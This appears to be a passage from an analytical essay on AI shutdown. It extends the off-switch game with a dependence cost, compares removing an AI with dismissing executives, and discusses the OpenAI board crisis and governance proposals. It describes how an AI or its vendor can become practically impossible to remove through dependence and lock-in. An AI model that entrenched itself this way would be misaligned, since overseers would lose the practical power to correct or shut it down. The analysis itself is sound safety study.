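In the game published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human loses nothing else by switching the robot off. If we add a loss *D* (for dependence), which includes all the other work that stops when the robot does, switching off is worth −*D*. The human then allows any action worth more than −*D*, which means she tolerates harm up to *D*.

If *D* is 6, she still stops the action worth −10, but she would allow one worth −5. Waiting for her decision is then worth

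0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

which is only 1.6 better than acting at once, compared with 4 when switching off was free. If *D* is 12, she allows even the action worth −10, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. The switch still works and the robot still waits for permission, but the human never refuses. An AI can therefore become impossible to remove in practice without resisting at all.

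The loss from switching off an AI usually comes at once, while the harm from keeping it on may build up gradually. Suppose the AI does 1 unit of harm every month and the loss from switching it off, *D*, is 6 units. Someone who compares each month's harm with *D* will never switch it off, even though the harm adds up to 24 units over two years.

Organisations and vendors can both change *D*. A vendor that stores a customer's records in a format no other system can read makes itself harder to replace, much as a chief executive does by making manager-specific investments. A customer that keeps a tested fallback lowers *D* and will then tolerate less harm.

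### Where the comparison breaks down

Directors can judge a chief executive partly because many have run companies themselves. An AI may be far more capable than any executive, and its overseers might be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E*, the chance that the board is itself informed, would then fall towards zero. The evidence on executives doesn't cover that situation. Share prices fell only slightly on average after chief executives died, but those companies could choose a successor from many people of similar ability.

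An executive usually works for one company, while a single model may serve thousands of organisations. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on the same model and its competitors together have room for 100 new customers. Each hospital can test a competitor's system and correctly conclude that it could switch if the others stayed. If a fault forces all of them to switch in the same week, 900 will have no replacement. The developer deciding whether to withdraw the model may also consider only its own lost income and not the hospitals' losses.

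People may also be unable to judge the loss, because they have forgotten how to do the work without the AI or need the AI to evaluate its own replacement. A trial is little use if they cannot tell good results from bad ones. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to a human and an AI that know different things, which is closer to this situation than a game in which the human always knows what an action is worth.

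Because of these differences, the record of executives is a poor guide to how much would be lost by removing a very capable AI. It is a better guide to how people would decide whether to remove one, because directors, officials and customers would still make that decision, and they might fear disruption or prefer to wait. Organisations can still find substitutes for today's models, as the Defense Department did for Claude.

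### What people concluded from the OpenAI crisis

In the summer of 2023, Sam Altman said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). After he returned, the philosopher Toby Ord said, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. According to Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023), pressure from investors overcame the safeguard that the board was supposed to provide.

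In a New York Times column reprinted in *Ezra Klein on AI* (Tony, 2023), Ezra Klein wrote that OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to push an off button, but the company had proved it could re-form elsewhere. If AI capabilities kept growing exponentially, he doubted that people could shut down systems that began to slip out of their control.

OpenAI's directors were dismissing a person, not switching off a model, so the comparison with AI is loose. The crisis still shows that people with a legal power may be unwilling to accept the consequences of using it, and the same could be true of people deciding whether to shut down an AI.

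Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma concluded in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (2023) that clever corporate structures cannot make AI companies restrain themselves. They argued that if society wants to slow the technology down, governments will have to do it, though they took no position on whether society should. Unlike OpenAI's directors, a government can overrule a company's investors and staff, but it can also depend on an AI, as the Defense Department did on Claude.

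Others doubt that the crisis holds a lesson about AI. IMD, a business school, saw "desperate amateurishness" in the firing and rehiring, which suggests a more competent board might have made the dismissal last. Klein himself said on a podcast that people on both sides had convinced him AI safety was not behind the dispute (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). Later testimony supports him only in part, because several of the directors' complaints about Altman's honesty concerned safety reviews.

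Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reject the usual conclusion that OpenAI's directors needed more protection from investors. They argue that directors who answer to nobody may overreach as well as fail to act. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker owned by Unilever, announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its products in Israel. The next year Unilever overrode them and arranged for that company to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors may likewise have made the company less safe, because safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

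That part of their argument is weaker because both of the researchers they name might have left anyway, and one of them, Mira Murati, testified that her own complaints were entirely about management.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a trust appoints some of the directors but a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust and remove them. They call this power a "kill switch". It would probably stop a board from destroying the company over a misjudgement. But it would also let investors overrule directors who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model, when the investors might have the most to lose from the withdrawal.
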